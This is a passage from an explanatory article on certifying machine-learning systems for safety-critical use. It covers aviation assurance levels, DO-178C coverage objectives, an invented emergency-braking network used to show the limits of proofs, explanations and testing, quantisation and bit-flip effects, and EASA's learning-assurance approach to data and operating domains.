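# Certifying machine-learning systems with formal verification, explanation, interpretability and conventional hardware and software certification

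## What it means to certify a machine-learning system

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, process or person meets stated requirements. Aviation authorities certify aircraft designs, auditing firms certify factories' quality controls, and licensing bodies certify pilots and doctors. Machine-learning systems are hard to certify in this way because they derive their behaviour from example data. An inspector of ordinary software can ask which requirement each line of code serves, but a trained model's behaviour depends on numbers set during training rather than written by a programmer. Engineers and regulators have therefore turned to other evidence, such as controls on the data, mathematical proofs, statistical tests, explanations of single outputs, and fallback systems that take over when the model fails.

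### Certificates and the work behind them

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the reference vocabulary, defines an attestation as a statement that a thing demonstrably fulfils specified requirements. An attestation is called a declaration if the maker issues it, and a certification if it comes from a party that is independent of the maker and has no interest in using the product. A certificate therefore covers only the specified requirements. It provides assurance, meaning confidence justified by evidence, but is not by itself a legal guarantee. An audit is one way to gather that evidence. The auditor collects information and judges how far the requirements are met, but the audit may well end without a certificate.

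Writers on machine learning use "certification" more loosely. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, uses the word in a broad sense that requires no outside authority. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) keeps the third party in its definition, and found no method at the time for certifying machine-learning software in that sense. The European Union's aviation safety agency has since proposed a set of detailed specifications, in November 2025, and a further guidance paper, in June 2026 (EASA, 2026).

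"Verification" and "validation" are more confusing, because three groups use them differently. For aircraft engineers, validation establishes that the requirements are complete and correct, and verification establishes that the design meets them. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the safety of systems in large aeroplanes, uses the words this way. A brake that stops a car in 40 metres, as specified, passes verification. If the specification should have required 30 metres, validation should have caught the error. For ISO/IEC, verification confirms a claim about past events or results, and validation confirms that a claim about future use is plausible. Machine-learning developers use a "validation set" of data to tune a model's settings. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois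 and Moss, 2023) points out that the final test needs separate data that the developers have never seen. Good results on a validation set therefore do not amount to validation in the aircraft engineers' sense.

Certificates also differ in what they cover. An aircraft's type certificate covers a product, specifically its design. A certificate under ISO 9001, the quality-management standard that the IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) gives as the most familiar case, covers how an organisation works but does not establish that any particular item it ships is good. A pilot's licence covers a person's knowledge and skill. In practice, the three depend on each other. When the FAA accepts that a catastrophic failure will not occur in service, it assumes that the factory builds the aircraft to the approved design and that crews and mechanics follow approved procedures. Likewise, a certificate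 for a company's handling of training data would not tell a regulator how well the resulting model performs, and a good model can still do harm if its operator misreads it.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers. It consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces any negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

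An invented network for emergency braking shows the whole mechanism. Its inputs are the gap *d* to the vehicle ahead, in metres, and the closing speed *v*, in metres per second. It has two neurons and one output:

- h₁ = max(0, 3v − d)
- h₂ = max(0, v − 20)
- score = h₁ + 2h₂ − 6

The car brakes when the score is above zero. At a closing speed of 15 and a gap of 30, h₁ is 15, h₂ is 0 and the score is 9, so the car brakes. At the same speed and a gap of 45, both neurons give 0, the score is −6 and the car drives on.

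In conventional software, an engineer would derive the numbers 3, 20, 2 and 6 from physics, but in machine learning, training finds them. Training starts with arbitrary weights, runs recorded situations through the network, compares each output with the right answer attached to the recording, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the developers freeze the weights. The result is the trained model, and the software that runs it on the target computer is the inference code. With frozen weights, the same input always gives the same output. Durand and colleagues exclude models that keep learning in service, because such a model would soon differ from the one that was checked.

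Suppose every recording came from a dry road. Training would produce weights that suit dry tarmac, and an engineer who read all the inference code would find no mistake in it and no mention of rain. Tambon and colleagues describe conventional programming as deductive, because programmers write the rules down, and machine learning as inductive, because training generalises rules from examples. The regulator EASA concludes that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process".

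Even careful training leaves errors, which Delseny and colleagues classify by source. The chosen type of network may be unable to represent the true relation, as when a network of two neurons is used to model a car's braking distance. The training data are only a sample of the situations that will occur. The search for weights can also stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best available. A code review will not find these errors because none of them is a programming mistake.

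### From the severity of a failure to an assurance level

In aviation, the amount of evidence a component needs depends on what happens when it fails. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, work out the effect of losing each one or having it malfunction, and assign that effect a severity class. The FAA sets a maximum probability for each class, and the industry's development guidelines give each class a letter, called the assurance level.

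| Severity | Typical effect | Target probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight extra work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
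| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

Engineers calculate this average probability by dividing the number of times they expect the failure over the life of all aircraft of a type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours. Over that period, a given hazardous failure with a probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour would occur about nine times, and a given catastrophic failure at 10⁻⁹ per hour would have less than one chance in ten of occurring. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it treats meeting the numerical targets as "some, but not necessarily sufficient" evidence in a design's favour.

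These figures suit parts that wear out or break. A design mistake is different because it is present in every aircraft from the first flight. Exhaustive testing can expose such mistakes in a simple system, but a complex system has too many states to test. For complex systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show with adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors in requirements, design and implementation. This work must be more rigorous when the possible failure is worse, and the letter indicates the rigour required. Level A software has therefore passed the most demanding checks in the software standard, DO-178C, but nobody has measured its failure rate to be one in a billion hours.

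A trained network resembles both software and hardware. Like software, it does not wear out, and every aircraft carries the same weights. But it gives wrong answers on some fraction of its inputs, which is much more like the failure rate of a hardware part. Durand and colleagues therefore ask for both a development process that matches the assurance level and an estimate of the failure probability across the operating conditions.

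A function's severity class depends on the system around it, so the design of that system can change the class. In an illustrative hazard analysis for an autonomous aircraft, Durand and colleagues classify a wrong pitch angle as catastrophic (level A), but a failure to detect the runway as only major (level C). The neural network that detects the runway does not operate the controls, and conventional systems limit and monitor its output. If the same network operated the controls directly, it could require far stronger evidence.

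### Verifiable, explainable and interpretable models

Proposals for closing the gap often call for models to be verifiable, explainable or interpretable. A model is verifiable if someone can prove that it has a precisely stated property for every input in a stated set. It is explainable if a separate method can account for an output after the fact. It is interpretable if a person can read and follow the model's own structure. Authors do not always distinguish explainable from interpretable models. Durand and colleagues, for instance, discuss under the heading of explainability attempts to make hidden layers interpretable.

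The braking network shows how much the difference matters. One requirement might be that the car must brake whenever the gap is 20 metres or less and the closing speed is between 10 and 30 metres per second. Within those limits, 3v − d is smallest at the lowest speed and the widest gap, where it equals 10. So h₁ is at least 10, h₂ is never negative, and the score is at least 4. The car therefore brakes in all of these infinitely many situations, which no amount of testing could have established. However, the proof assumes that the sensor reports the true gap, and it does not establish whether 20 metres is the right threshold.

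An explanation starts from a single event. After the hard stop at a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 15, an investigator might ask what triggered it. A suitable method could show that, at the same speed, the car would not have braked if the gap had been 39 metres or more. This is correct and helps reconstruct the incident, but it gives no assurance about any other stop.

The system has a serious defect that neither piece of evidence reveals. Above a closing speed of 23 metres per second, 2h₂ alone exceeds 6, so the car brakes hard even if the vehicle ahead is a kilometre away. The proof could not reveal this because the requirement stated when the car must brake but not when it must not. Someone who reads the three formulas can find the defect in a minute, which is the advantage of an interpretable model. A readable rule can still be wrong, but a reviewer has a fair chance of seeing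 the error. A simpler rule, such as "brake when the gap in metres is less than three times the closing speed", is even easier to check, and a reader can see just as easily that it does not account for wet roads.

The difficulty is the size of the networks, which often have millions of weights in real use. No short rule is known for recognising a runway in a camera image. Delseny and colleagues rate linear models, which just add up weighted inputs, as easy to interpret but poor at complex problems. Durand and colleagues go further and would treat the network as a black box, testing it from outside across its whole range of conditions. They argue that restricting engineers to interpretable models would give up the safety gains that machine learning offers. They found the formal verifiers of 2023 too slow for real aerospace models. They consider explanations helpful for debugging but unnecessary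 for certification, which in their view depends on overall performance.

That position is strong if the tests cover the conditions well. Tests would expose the false braking above 23 metres per second only if they included high closing speeds at long range, and a tester who does not suspect a fault there may include very few such cases. EASA's framework still includes explainability as a theme, and the depth of explanation depends on the use.

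### A proposal to combine the evidence

In *Certifiable Artificial Intelligence Through Data Fusion*, Blasch, Bin and Liu (2021) made an early proposal to combine verifiable, explainable and interpretable AI with the established certification of hardware, software and users, much as a driving licence assumes an approved car. They warn that certifying the human and the machine separately does not necessarily certify the system they form together.

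They distinguish three approaches to certification. *Quantitative bounds* are limits on measured performance, such as the accuracy of object detection. *Qualitative appreciation* concerns whether the output helps a person decide; their example is a heat map that marks where in an image the system has recognised an object. *Documentation of use* is a manual that states the intended use, limits and warnings. These are reasonable headings for a file of evidence, but they do not specify how much of each a regulator should demand. Users can also trust a heat map that is inaccurate, so qualitative appreciation cannot make up for a weakness in the quantitative bounds.

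Blasch and colleagues call their worked example notional. It concerns image fusion, the merging of pictures from different sensors into one. They took visible-light and infrared images from a database for automatic target recognition and showed results for three distances and three views. They presented two of the many available fusion methods, a conventional filtering technique (anisotropic diffusion) and a neural network. After comparing fused images with visible-light images alone, they suggested that certification could cover distances of less than 4 kilometres.

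The published measurements give this limit little support. At each of the three distances, the filter scored higher on three of the six measures of image quality and the network scored higher on the other three. Blasch and colleagues concede that such inconsistency makes it difficult to certify a method. The scores also do not fall steadily with distance; the filter's signal-to-noise ratio was highest at the third. The two methods differ much more clearly in speed. At the first distance the filter took 0.054 seconds and the network took 40.783. If that is the time for one pair of images, an aircraft closing at 100 metres per second would cover the full 4 kilometres before the fused picture was ready. In Blasch and colleagues' list of examples, processing time is the property for which a software routine would be certified.

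The proposal's main omission is a requirement to certify against. Blasch and colleagues argue for the 4-kilometre range without stating a minimum accuracy, a confidence interval or the severity of a missed target. A drone surveying farmland may just need a second pass over the field after a miss at that range, but a miss by a system that keeps two aircraft apart may destroy both. The same curve of accuracy against distance would then have to meet a requirement thousands of times stricter.

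## Software and hardware standards applied to a trained network

Aircraft developers use three main standards to determine what work an assurance level requires: ARP4754B for the whole system, DO-178C for its software, and DO-254 for its electronic hardware. Regulators accept these standards as one way to show that a system performs its intended function safely in all foreseeable conditions. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, expect that legal requirement to stay the same for models whose training ends before they enter service. They think the difficulty lies in the standards, which are based on the assumption that a programmer wrote every instruction to meet a known requirement.

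### From a requirement to tested code

DO-178C, published in 2011, lets the developer choose the programming language and working method. It lists objectives, and the developer must supply evidence for each one that applies. The emergency brake from the previous section illustrates the steps, although it is in a car rather than an aircraft. Suppose programmers build it without machine learning, with a rule that the car brakes when the gap *d* in metres is less than three times the closing speed *v* in metres per second.

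1. System engineers state what the function must do: the car brakes automatically when it comes too close to the vehicle ahead.
2. The software team writes high-level requirements, which describe the software's behaviour from outside: it commands braking whenever *d* is less than 3*v*, at most 50 milliseconds after a sensor reading.
3. The team adds low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for someone to write the code without further questions: multiply *v* by 3, compare *d* with the result, and set the brake command to 1 if *d* is smaller and to 0 otherwise.
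4. A programmer writes the source code, and a compiler translates it into the executable code that runs in the vehicle.
5. The team records links between every requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that check it, so that a reviewer can follow them in both directions.
6. Testers derive test cases from the requirements. Some use normal values, such as a gap of 30 and a speed of 15, and others use abnormal ones, such as a negative gap.
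7. A tool records which parts of the code the tests executed. Engineers call this structural coverage.

Tracing requirements down to the code exposes any that nobody implemented, and tracing the code back up to the requirements exposes instructions that nobody asked for, such as a line left over from a trial that switches the brake off at low speed. Structural coverage can also catch that line. If no test has executed it, either the tests or the requirements are incomplete, or the line should not be there. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a study by aircraft makers, the FAA and NASA, explains that tracing and coverage together support the claims that the software does what its developers intended and that it does nothing else.

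Coverage has three degrees of strictness. Take the instruction "if the gap is below the limit and the sensor is healthy, brake". Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every line, which a single test with both conditions true does here. Decision coverage also requires a test in which the car does not brake. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the gap condition false, and one with only the sensor condition false.

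### Objectives at each assurance level

The number of objectives depends on the assurance level, and the largest drop comes between Level C and Level D.

| Assurance level | Objectives in DO-178C | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | 69 | Statement and decision |
| C | 62 | Statement |
| D | 26 | None |
| E | 0 | None |

Level A has only two more objectives than Level B. One is MC/DC, and the other is a check on machine code that the compiler adds with no counterpart in the source code. Level A also requires someone independent of the developer to check more of the results.

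At Level D, DO-178C drops most of its checks on the software's internals, and only nine of its 43 verification objectives apply. The developer must still write high-level requirements, check that they are accurate and consistent, and test the finished program against them, but does not have to write low-level requirements, review the source code or measure structural coverage.

### The system and its hardware

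ARP4754B, published in 2023, is the current edition of the system standard. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) lists it beside DO-178C and DO-200B, the standard for processing aeronautical data such as navigation databases, and finds that these standards do not fully cover the difficulties of AI. AVSI describes the process under the previous edition, ARP4754A. Once each aircraft function has an assurance level, engineers choose an architecture, which may include a backup or a monitor, and assign a level to each piece of hardware and software.

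The standard's objectives treat a component as a black box. They concern its requirements, its place in the architecture and its tests after integration, so they can apply to a neural network with little change. The safety assessment, however, depends on what happens inside the component. AVSI points out that the assessment relies on development assurance, rather than a failure rate, to account for the software's contribution. If the software standard cannot provide that assurance for a neural network, the system assessment is weaker as a result.

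DO-254 follows much the same pattern for electronics. Designers write requirements, derive a design and test it. At the higher assurance levels, they also use elemental analysis, the hardware counterpart of structural coverage, to show that each part of the circuit serves a requirement. Many designers write the circuit for a programmable or custom chip in a hardware description language, and a neural network written that way raises the same questions as one in ordinary code.

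### Tracing and coverage for learned weights

The inference code for one layer of a neural network can be very short:

```
for each neuron i in the layer
    sum = constant[i]
    for each input j
        sum = sum + weight[i][j] * input[j]
    if sum < 0 then sum = 0
    output[i] = sum
```

These lines of code could also implement a layer of a thousand neurons, with larger tables of weights. DO-178C works well here. Each line performs a stated piece of arithmetic, so a reviewer can trace it to a low-level requirement. Ordinary reviews and tests can find programming mistakes such as a wrong index or a table that overruns its memory.

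With a closing speed of 15 and a gap of 30, this code computes a sum of 3 × 15 − 30 = 15 for the first neuron in the braking network's first layer and 15 − 20 = −5 for the second. This test runs every line, takes both branches of the check for a negative sum, and enters and exits both loops. Because each decision contains a single condition, the test achieves statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC for the layer. It does not reveal that the network brakes for a vehicle a kilometre away when the closing speed exceeds 23 metres per second.

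The same test can also miss a badly wrong weight. If the 3 becomes 30, the first sum becomes 420. The car still brakes, which is correct at this distance, and coverage is still complete. But at the same speed the car would now also brake for a vehicle 400 metres ahead. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites an experiment on real networks in which a single random input executed all of the code. The paper concludes that a developer can meet the coverage objectives for a neural network, but that doing so reveals little, because the network's behaviour depends on its data tables and coverage measures only track control flow.

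Researchers have proposed replacement measures for networks, such as the share of neurons that produce an output above zero during the tests. This measure is more closely tied to the weights than counting lines of code, but it also fails for the braking network. At a closing speed of 25 and a gap of 30, both neurons are active and the car rightly brakes, so one correct test gives full neuron coverage without revealing the false braking at long range. Dmitriev and colleagues consider most new methods of this kind to be still at an early stage.

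Tracing weights to requirements fails for a related reason. A reader might connect the weight 3 in the braking network to a three-second following distance, but in a network with millions of weights, each one contributes to many outputs and none implements a requirement of its own. Durand and colleagues point out that the weights come from the training examples, so a developer would have to map the examples to requirements before tracing any weight to a requirement.

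DO-178C has a category, the parameter data item, for values outside a program's code that affect its behaviour. An airport database is a typical example. A checker can compare each runway length in it with a survey, but there is no such reference for a network's weights. The standard requires the developer to verify all behaviour that results from a parameter data item. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for large networks, and they keep the weights out of the category.

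| Kind of evidence | For the inference code | For the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration control | Works as usual | Works, though the data sets can be very large |
| Tracing | Each line performs a stated operation | No weight corresponds to a requirement |
| Human review | Finds programming mistakes | A reader cannot judge whether a value is right |
| Tests against requirements | Expose wrong arithmetic and memory errors | Sample the behaviour at chosen points |
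| Structural coverage | Complete after one or a few tests | Gives no information |

Planning, quality assurance and liaison with the certification authority also apply to a trained network, because these objectives do not depend on the technology. A company can therefore comply with a large part of DO-178C and still have little evidence about how its network behaves.

### The 2021 statement of concerns

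The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, formed a joint working group on AI in 2019. It grew to more than 500 engineers, including members from the authorities and manufacturers. In April 2021 the group published its review of existing standards as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021; AIR6988) and EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021; ER-022). EUROCAE describes its version as a gap analysis of how and why the existing standards cannot reliably serve. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, in *Aviation Week*, reported the review's conclusion that the existing standards were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry would need new means of compliance.

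*EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021), a talk by three of the group's leading members, sets out the main difficulties. The first is that nobody can write a complete specification for tasks such as detecting pedestrians or runways. The developer instead collects a very large number of images and, as Vidot and colleagues describe, relies on them to complete the requirement.

The argument becomes circular if the images are the specification, because a network that learned faithfully from bad images then meets its specification, and a checker has no basis for calling the images bad. Someone must therefore state, independently of the data, what the function has to do and in which conditions. AVSI reached a similar conclusion a year earlier, finding that a training set may be incomplete or unrepresentative and is not by itself an adequate substitute for a specification.

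The talk's other difficulties concern data, robustness and explanation. A developer has to show that the data represent the conditions of use, that the model tolerates disturbed inputs and small changes to the training set, and that any explanation of an output is correct and makes sense to the engineer, pilot or investigator who receives it. These requirements have no real counterpart in DO-178C, because a programmer normally designs the link between input and output.

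Gabreau and colleagues proposed keeping the existing standards and adding a new one between the system level and the software and hardware levels. To write it, the working group would list the errors that could occur at each stage of a model's development, such as wrong labels on images, and work out the worst credible effect of each on the model. It would then set objectives to prevent or detect the errors that affect safety, with stricter objectives at higher assurance levels. The group planned a first edition for 2022, but the work took longer. The seventh draft of the standard, ED-324/ARP6983, went out for open consultation, according to Urban Air Mobility News' *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products' development and certification*.

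AVSI considered a more radical change, the Overarching Properties that the FAA was studying, which would replace the long list of objectives with three properties. *Intent* means that the stated behaviour is complete and correct, *correctness* that the product behaves as stated, and *innocuity* that anything in the product beyond the stated behaviour has no unacceptable effect on safety. The braking network satisfies correctness because it meets its one stated requirement. However, that requirement is incomplete, so the network fails on intent, and its false braking at long range violates innocuity. This diagnoses the problem more clearly than a coverage figure of 100 per cent does. But the developer still has to find the false braking, and AVSI expected these properties to be just as hard to demonstrate for a network as the old objectives.

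### The argument for Level D

Dmitriev and colleagues argued that developers could already certify a network at Level D, where a failure causes no more than slight extra work or discomfort, without waiting for a new standard. A system that transcribes radio messages for a crew who also hear them might fall into this level, if the safety assessment confirms it.

Their argument depends on assigning training to the system level, before software development begins. The software team then receives a finished network with frozen weights and treats it as a set of low-level requirements, since its multiplications and additions are precise enough to turn directly into code. The high-level requirements are the written requirements that guided the training. Treating a model as low-level requirements has a precedent in DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based development, in which engineers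 draw a control function as a diagram and derive the source code from it.

With the network in this position, the difficult objectives concern low-level requirements and the code beneath them, and Level D includes none of those objectives. The developer still has to write the high-level requirements in ordinary language, test the executable program against them with normal and abnormal inputs, show that the tests cover every requirement, and confirm that the program works on the target computer. Dmitriev and colleagues checked each objective and found that a developer could meet every applicable one with established methods. They reached the same conclusion for the hardware and system standards.

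The argument is consistent, and it holds the network to the same standard as conventional Level D software, whose internals nobody has to inspect either. However, it shows compliance rather than good performance. For the transcription system, a written requirement might be that 95 per cent of words are correct. A test can confirm this on a collection of recordings, but DO-178C gives no rule for choosing them, so a system could pass on recordings without strong accents or radio noise and still perform poorly in use.

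Dmitriev and colleagues build the weights into the code instead of declaring them as parameter data, so the developer does not have to meet the objective to verify the whole file. But this also means that every retraining produces new executable code, and the company cannot simply load a new file of weights as an airline loads a new navigation database.

At Level C, the objectives for low-level requirements apply again. The developer would have to show that the network's contents are accurate and consistent, trace them to the high-level requirements, and show that the tests cover them. DO-331 partly helps, because it lets developers count simulation of a model towards many of these objectives, and running the network on test data resembles such a simulation. But the developer would then have to verify that the test data are correct and complete. Tracing and coverage remain unsolved, and Dmitriev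 and colleagues left the higher levels to later work. Their argument therefore stops one level below Level C, which Durand and colleagues' runway detector requires.

### From the trained model to the target computer

Developers usually train a network on powerful machines and then move it to a much smaller computer in the vehicle. The program that runs in flight can therefore differ from the one that passed tests on the training machine. To address this, AVSI recommends three separate data sets: one to train the network, one to test the trained model, and one to check the executable code on its final hardware. AVSI considers the production of that code to be covered by existing standards, and Vidot and colleagues similarly describe most concerns about memory, computing power and deterministic behaviour as classical.

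The move begins when the training software exports the network to a file that lists its operations, their order and the weights. ONNX is a widely used format for such files. Mistakes can enter if two programs interpret an operation differently, or if the file omits a step that prepared the inputs during training. Swapping the braking network's two inputs would cause an error even if the exported weights were correct. At a speed of 15 and a gap of 45, the trained model lets the car drive on, but with the two numbers swapped its score is 164 and the car brakes.

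The next step is quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and time. Training software commonly uses 32 bits per weight, and a small computer may use 8. An 8-bit number can take 256 values, so the developer chooses a step size and rounds each weight to the nearest step. With steps of 0.25, the available values run from −32 to 31.75. If training had produced a first weight of 3.1 instead of 3, rounding would change it to 3.0. At a closing speed of 20, the trained model would then brake at any gap below 56 metres, but the quantised model would brake only below 54.

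A code generator then turns the file into source code, and a compiler turns that into machine code. Dmitriev and colleagues note that the mathematical library for the matrix operations needs its own written requirements. If the developer relies on a tool's output without checking it, the tool must also be qualified. In *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, an analysis of processors for cars, Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026) count tool qualification among the largest and least discussed costs of certification.

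Even correct tools can change the results slightly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting 100 million from 100 million and then adding 1 gives 1. A compiler or graphics processor that reorders a long sum for speed may produce a different score from the same weights. Rounding can also undermine a mathematical proof about the trained model.

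A developer can look for these differences by running both versions on the same inputs. This comparison does not require correct answers, so the developer can use recordings without labelling them. But the versions can disagree over a very narrow range of inputs. If a tester chose gaps at random between 0 and 1,000 metres at a speed of 20, only one test in 500 would fall between 54 and 56 metres.

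A proof can cover the whole range at once. Rounding has changed the first weight by 0.1, so for closing speeds up to 30 the sum in the first neuron changes by at most 3. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the score also changes by at most 3. Whenever the trained model's score is above 3, the quantised model will certainly brake too, so only the few situations with lower positive scores still need checking. In a deep network, each layer can multiply the possible difference, so a bound calculated in this simple way may soon become too wide to be useful.

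### Timing and complex processors

The answer must also arrive in time. Worst-case execution time is the longest time that a program can take on a given computer. It is easier to predict for a neural network with fixed layers, because the network performs practically the same operations for every input. A conventional program that searches for objects may need far longer on a crowded image than on an empty one. A network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons always needs a million multiplications, which take 10 milliseconds on a processor that performs 100 million per second.

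The hardware makes the network's execution time harder to predict. A weight may already be in the processor's fast memory or may have to come from slower memory, and other programs on the same chip may be using the connection to that memory. The longest time observed in tests may therefore be shorter than the worst case. Engineers need detailed knowledge of the processor to calculate a safe upper limit, but manufacturers of complex commercial chips often keep some of those details secret. Delseny and colleagues do not analyze implementation, but they mention predictable response times and floating-point effects among the concerns it raises.

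Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit neural networks because they perform many multiplications at once, but they fit DO-254 much less well because a buyer cannot trace the parts of a commercial chip to the requirements of an aircraft function. Dmitriev and colleagues found no specific objectives for such GPUs in DO-254. The 2018 European guidance they examined covered GPUs only for cockpit displays and added no objectives at Level D. They therefore proposed treating a GPU like an ordinary commercial microprocessor, whose assurance comes from the software that runs on it. They also warned that chips with many cores are a certification problem even without machine learning. At higher levels, a developer who moves a network to a GPU to meet a deadline may find the timing and hardware evidence harder to produce.

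### Random hardware faults

The mistakes discussed so far are present in every copy of a product, but hardware can also fail at random. A cosmic-ray particle may strike a memory cell and change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, which engineers call a bit flip. The effect on a neural network depends on which bit changes, as a calculation for the braking network's first weight shows. The weight is 3, stored in the usual 32-bit format, and the closing speed is 15.

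| Flipped bit | New value of the weight | Effect on braking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Brakes below 39 metres |
| Last bit of the fraction | About 3.0000002 | No noticeable change |
| First bit of the fraction | 2 | Brakes only below 24 metres |
| Sign | −3 | Never brakes at this speed |
| Second bit of the exponent | About 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | Brakes at any distance |

Most of the 32 bits encode the fraction, and flipping the later ones does little harm. Flipping an exponent bit or the sign bit can disable the function completely. Quantisation partly limits the damage. In the 8-bit format with steps of 0.25, no single flip can produce an astronomical value, and the worst turns the 3 into −29. But the car would still fail to brake, so a smaller numerical error is not necessarily safer.

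The effect also depends on where the flip occurs. A changed weight affects every later decision until the computer reloads the file, whereas a changed intermediate result affects only one calculation, and ReLU may remove the error. In the earlier example, the second neuron's sum was −5. If a flip changes it to −7, the neuron still outputs 0, but if the flip changes the sign, the neuron wrongly outputs 5 and adds 10 to the score.

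The usual protections work on the hardware and do not depend on what the network has learned. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each group of data, and common versions can repair one wrong bit and detect two. Dual-core lockstep runs the same instructions on two processor cores and compares the results. A mismatch reveals a fault and can trigger a safe response. Andreasyan and colleagues describe a commercial processor core with both protections, the D45-SE from Andes Technology. In 2025 the company announced that the testing body SGS-TÜV Saar had certified the core to level D, the most demanding level of the car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262. Aviation orders its levels the other way, with A as the most demanding.

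Developers test such protections with fault injection, deliberately introducing errors and observing the result. They can rarely test every possible fault. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 32 million possible single-bit flips, and testing each one on 1,000 images at 10 milliseconds an image would take about ten years on one computer. Andreasyan and colleagues suggest that a learning algorithm could choose the most informative faults to inject next, but their paper is analytical and includes no experiment measuring how much time this would save.

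Certifying a processor core covers how it responds to hardware faults. If a network was trained only on dry roads, two cores running it in lockstep will compute the same wrong braking distance in the rain, so comparing their outputs will not reveal the error. Andreasyan and colleagues place perception failures under a separate car standard, ISO 21448, because such failures can occur even when every component works as designed.

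The same limit applies to redundancy in aircraft. Designers often run identical software on several independent computers, so that the others can outvote one with a faulty memory cell. AVSI notes that the extra computers protect only against hardware failures, so the software itself must be good enough. If three computers carry the same weights and receive the same misleading image, they will all give the same wrong answer, and voting will not catch the error.

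## Defining the operating conditions, the data and the training process

No low-level requirement explains a trained network's weights, so learning assurance covers what produced them: the operating conditions the developer planned for, the recordings, their labels and the training settings. It involves setting requirements for each of these, checking that the developer met them, and then measuring the finished model's performance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as sufficient confidence that the developer has found and corrected the errors in the learning process, so that the model reaches the required performance.

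The method comes from two joint projects that EASA ran between 2019 and 2021 with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based aids for pilots. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which goes down from requirements to code and back up through tests. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a W instead, made of two Vs. The first goes down from requirements through data to training, then up to a verified trained model. The second goes down to the inference code, then up to tests on the aircraft's own computer.

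### Requirements and the operational design domain

The W-shaped process begins with system-level requirements, as conventional development does. For example, engineers building a hypothetical camera system to warn the pilot of a light aircraft about other traffic might require it to report at least 95 per cent of aircraft within 3 kilometres, with no more than one false alarm per flight hour. In its concept paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, EASA also asks for requirements on security, interfaces and data recording, and for a way to detect inputs outside the intended conditions.

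The developer states the operating conditions in two layers. The operational domain describes the conditions in which the whole system will work, for example in daylight, outside cloud and below 10,000 feet. The operational design domain (ODD) covers only the machine-learning part and adds properties that matter only to the model, such as image contrast or blur from a vibrating camera. Werner and colleagues point out that carmakers use "ODD" for the whole system, so a car's ODD corresponds to EASA's operational domain.

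The operational design domain (ODD) and the operational domain can have different ranges. If the camera performs poorly in haze, the developer may limit the ODD to visibility of at least 8 kilometres, although the aircraft may fly in as little as 5. The rest of the system must then handle visibility between 5 and 8 kilometres, perhaps by telling the pilot that detection is unavailable. Occasionally the ODD is wider than the operational domain, because training on more extreme conditions can improve performance near the limits. EASA wants subject experts to review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on each other.

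During that review, someone may notice an omission, such as a list of conditions for a braking network that leaves out the road surface. EASA does not prescribe how to draw up the list, so Werner and colleagues propose a sequence of steps and a standard table, which they applied to a collision-avoidance system. Their ODD was more detailed than earlier ones for the same use, though they concede that their framework fulfils only some of EASA's objectives.

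### Collecting and labelling the data

The developer sets data quality requirements for each ODD parameter, covering accuracy, resolution, origin, labelling and protection against corruption. The problems EASA lists include data that all comes from a single source, a collection camera that differs from the one used in service, and the removal of unusual images as presumed errors. Labelling also needs written rules. If one person marks a four-pixel speck as an aircraft and another ignores it, the model will be trained on inconsistent labels.

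The developer must be able to trace every data item back to its source and reproduce every change made to it. Where recordings are scarce, EASA accepts altered copies of existing ones, such as rotated images, and synthetic data from simulators. It prefers real recordings for the final test, with synthetic data for cases such as flight at or beyond the aircraft's limits.

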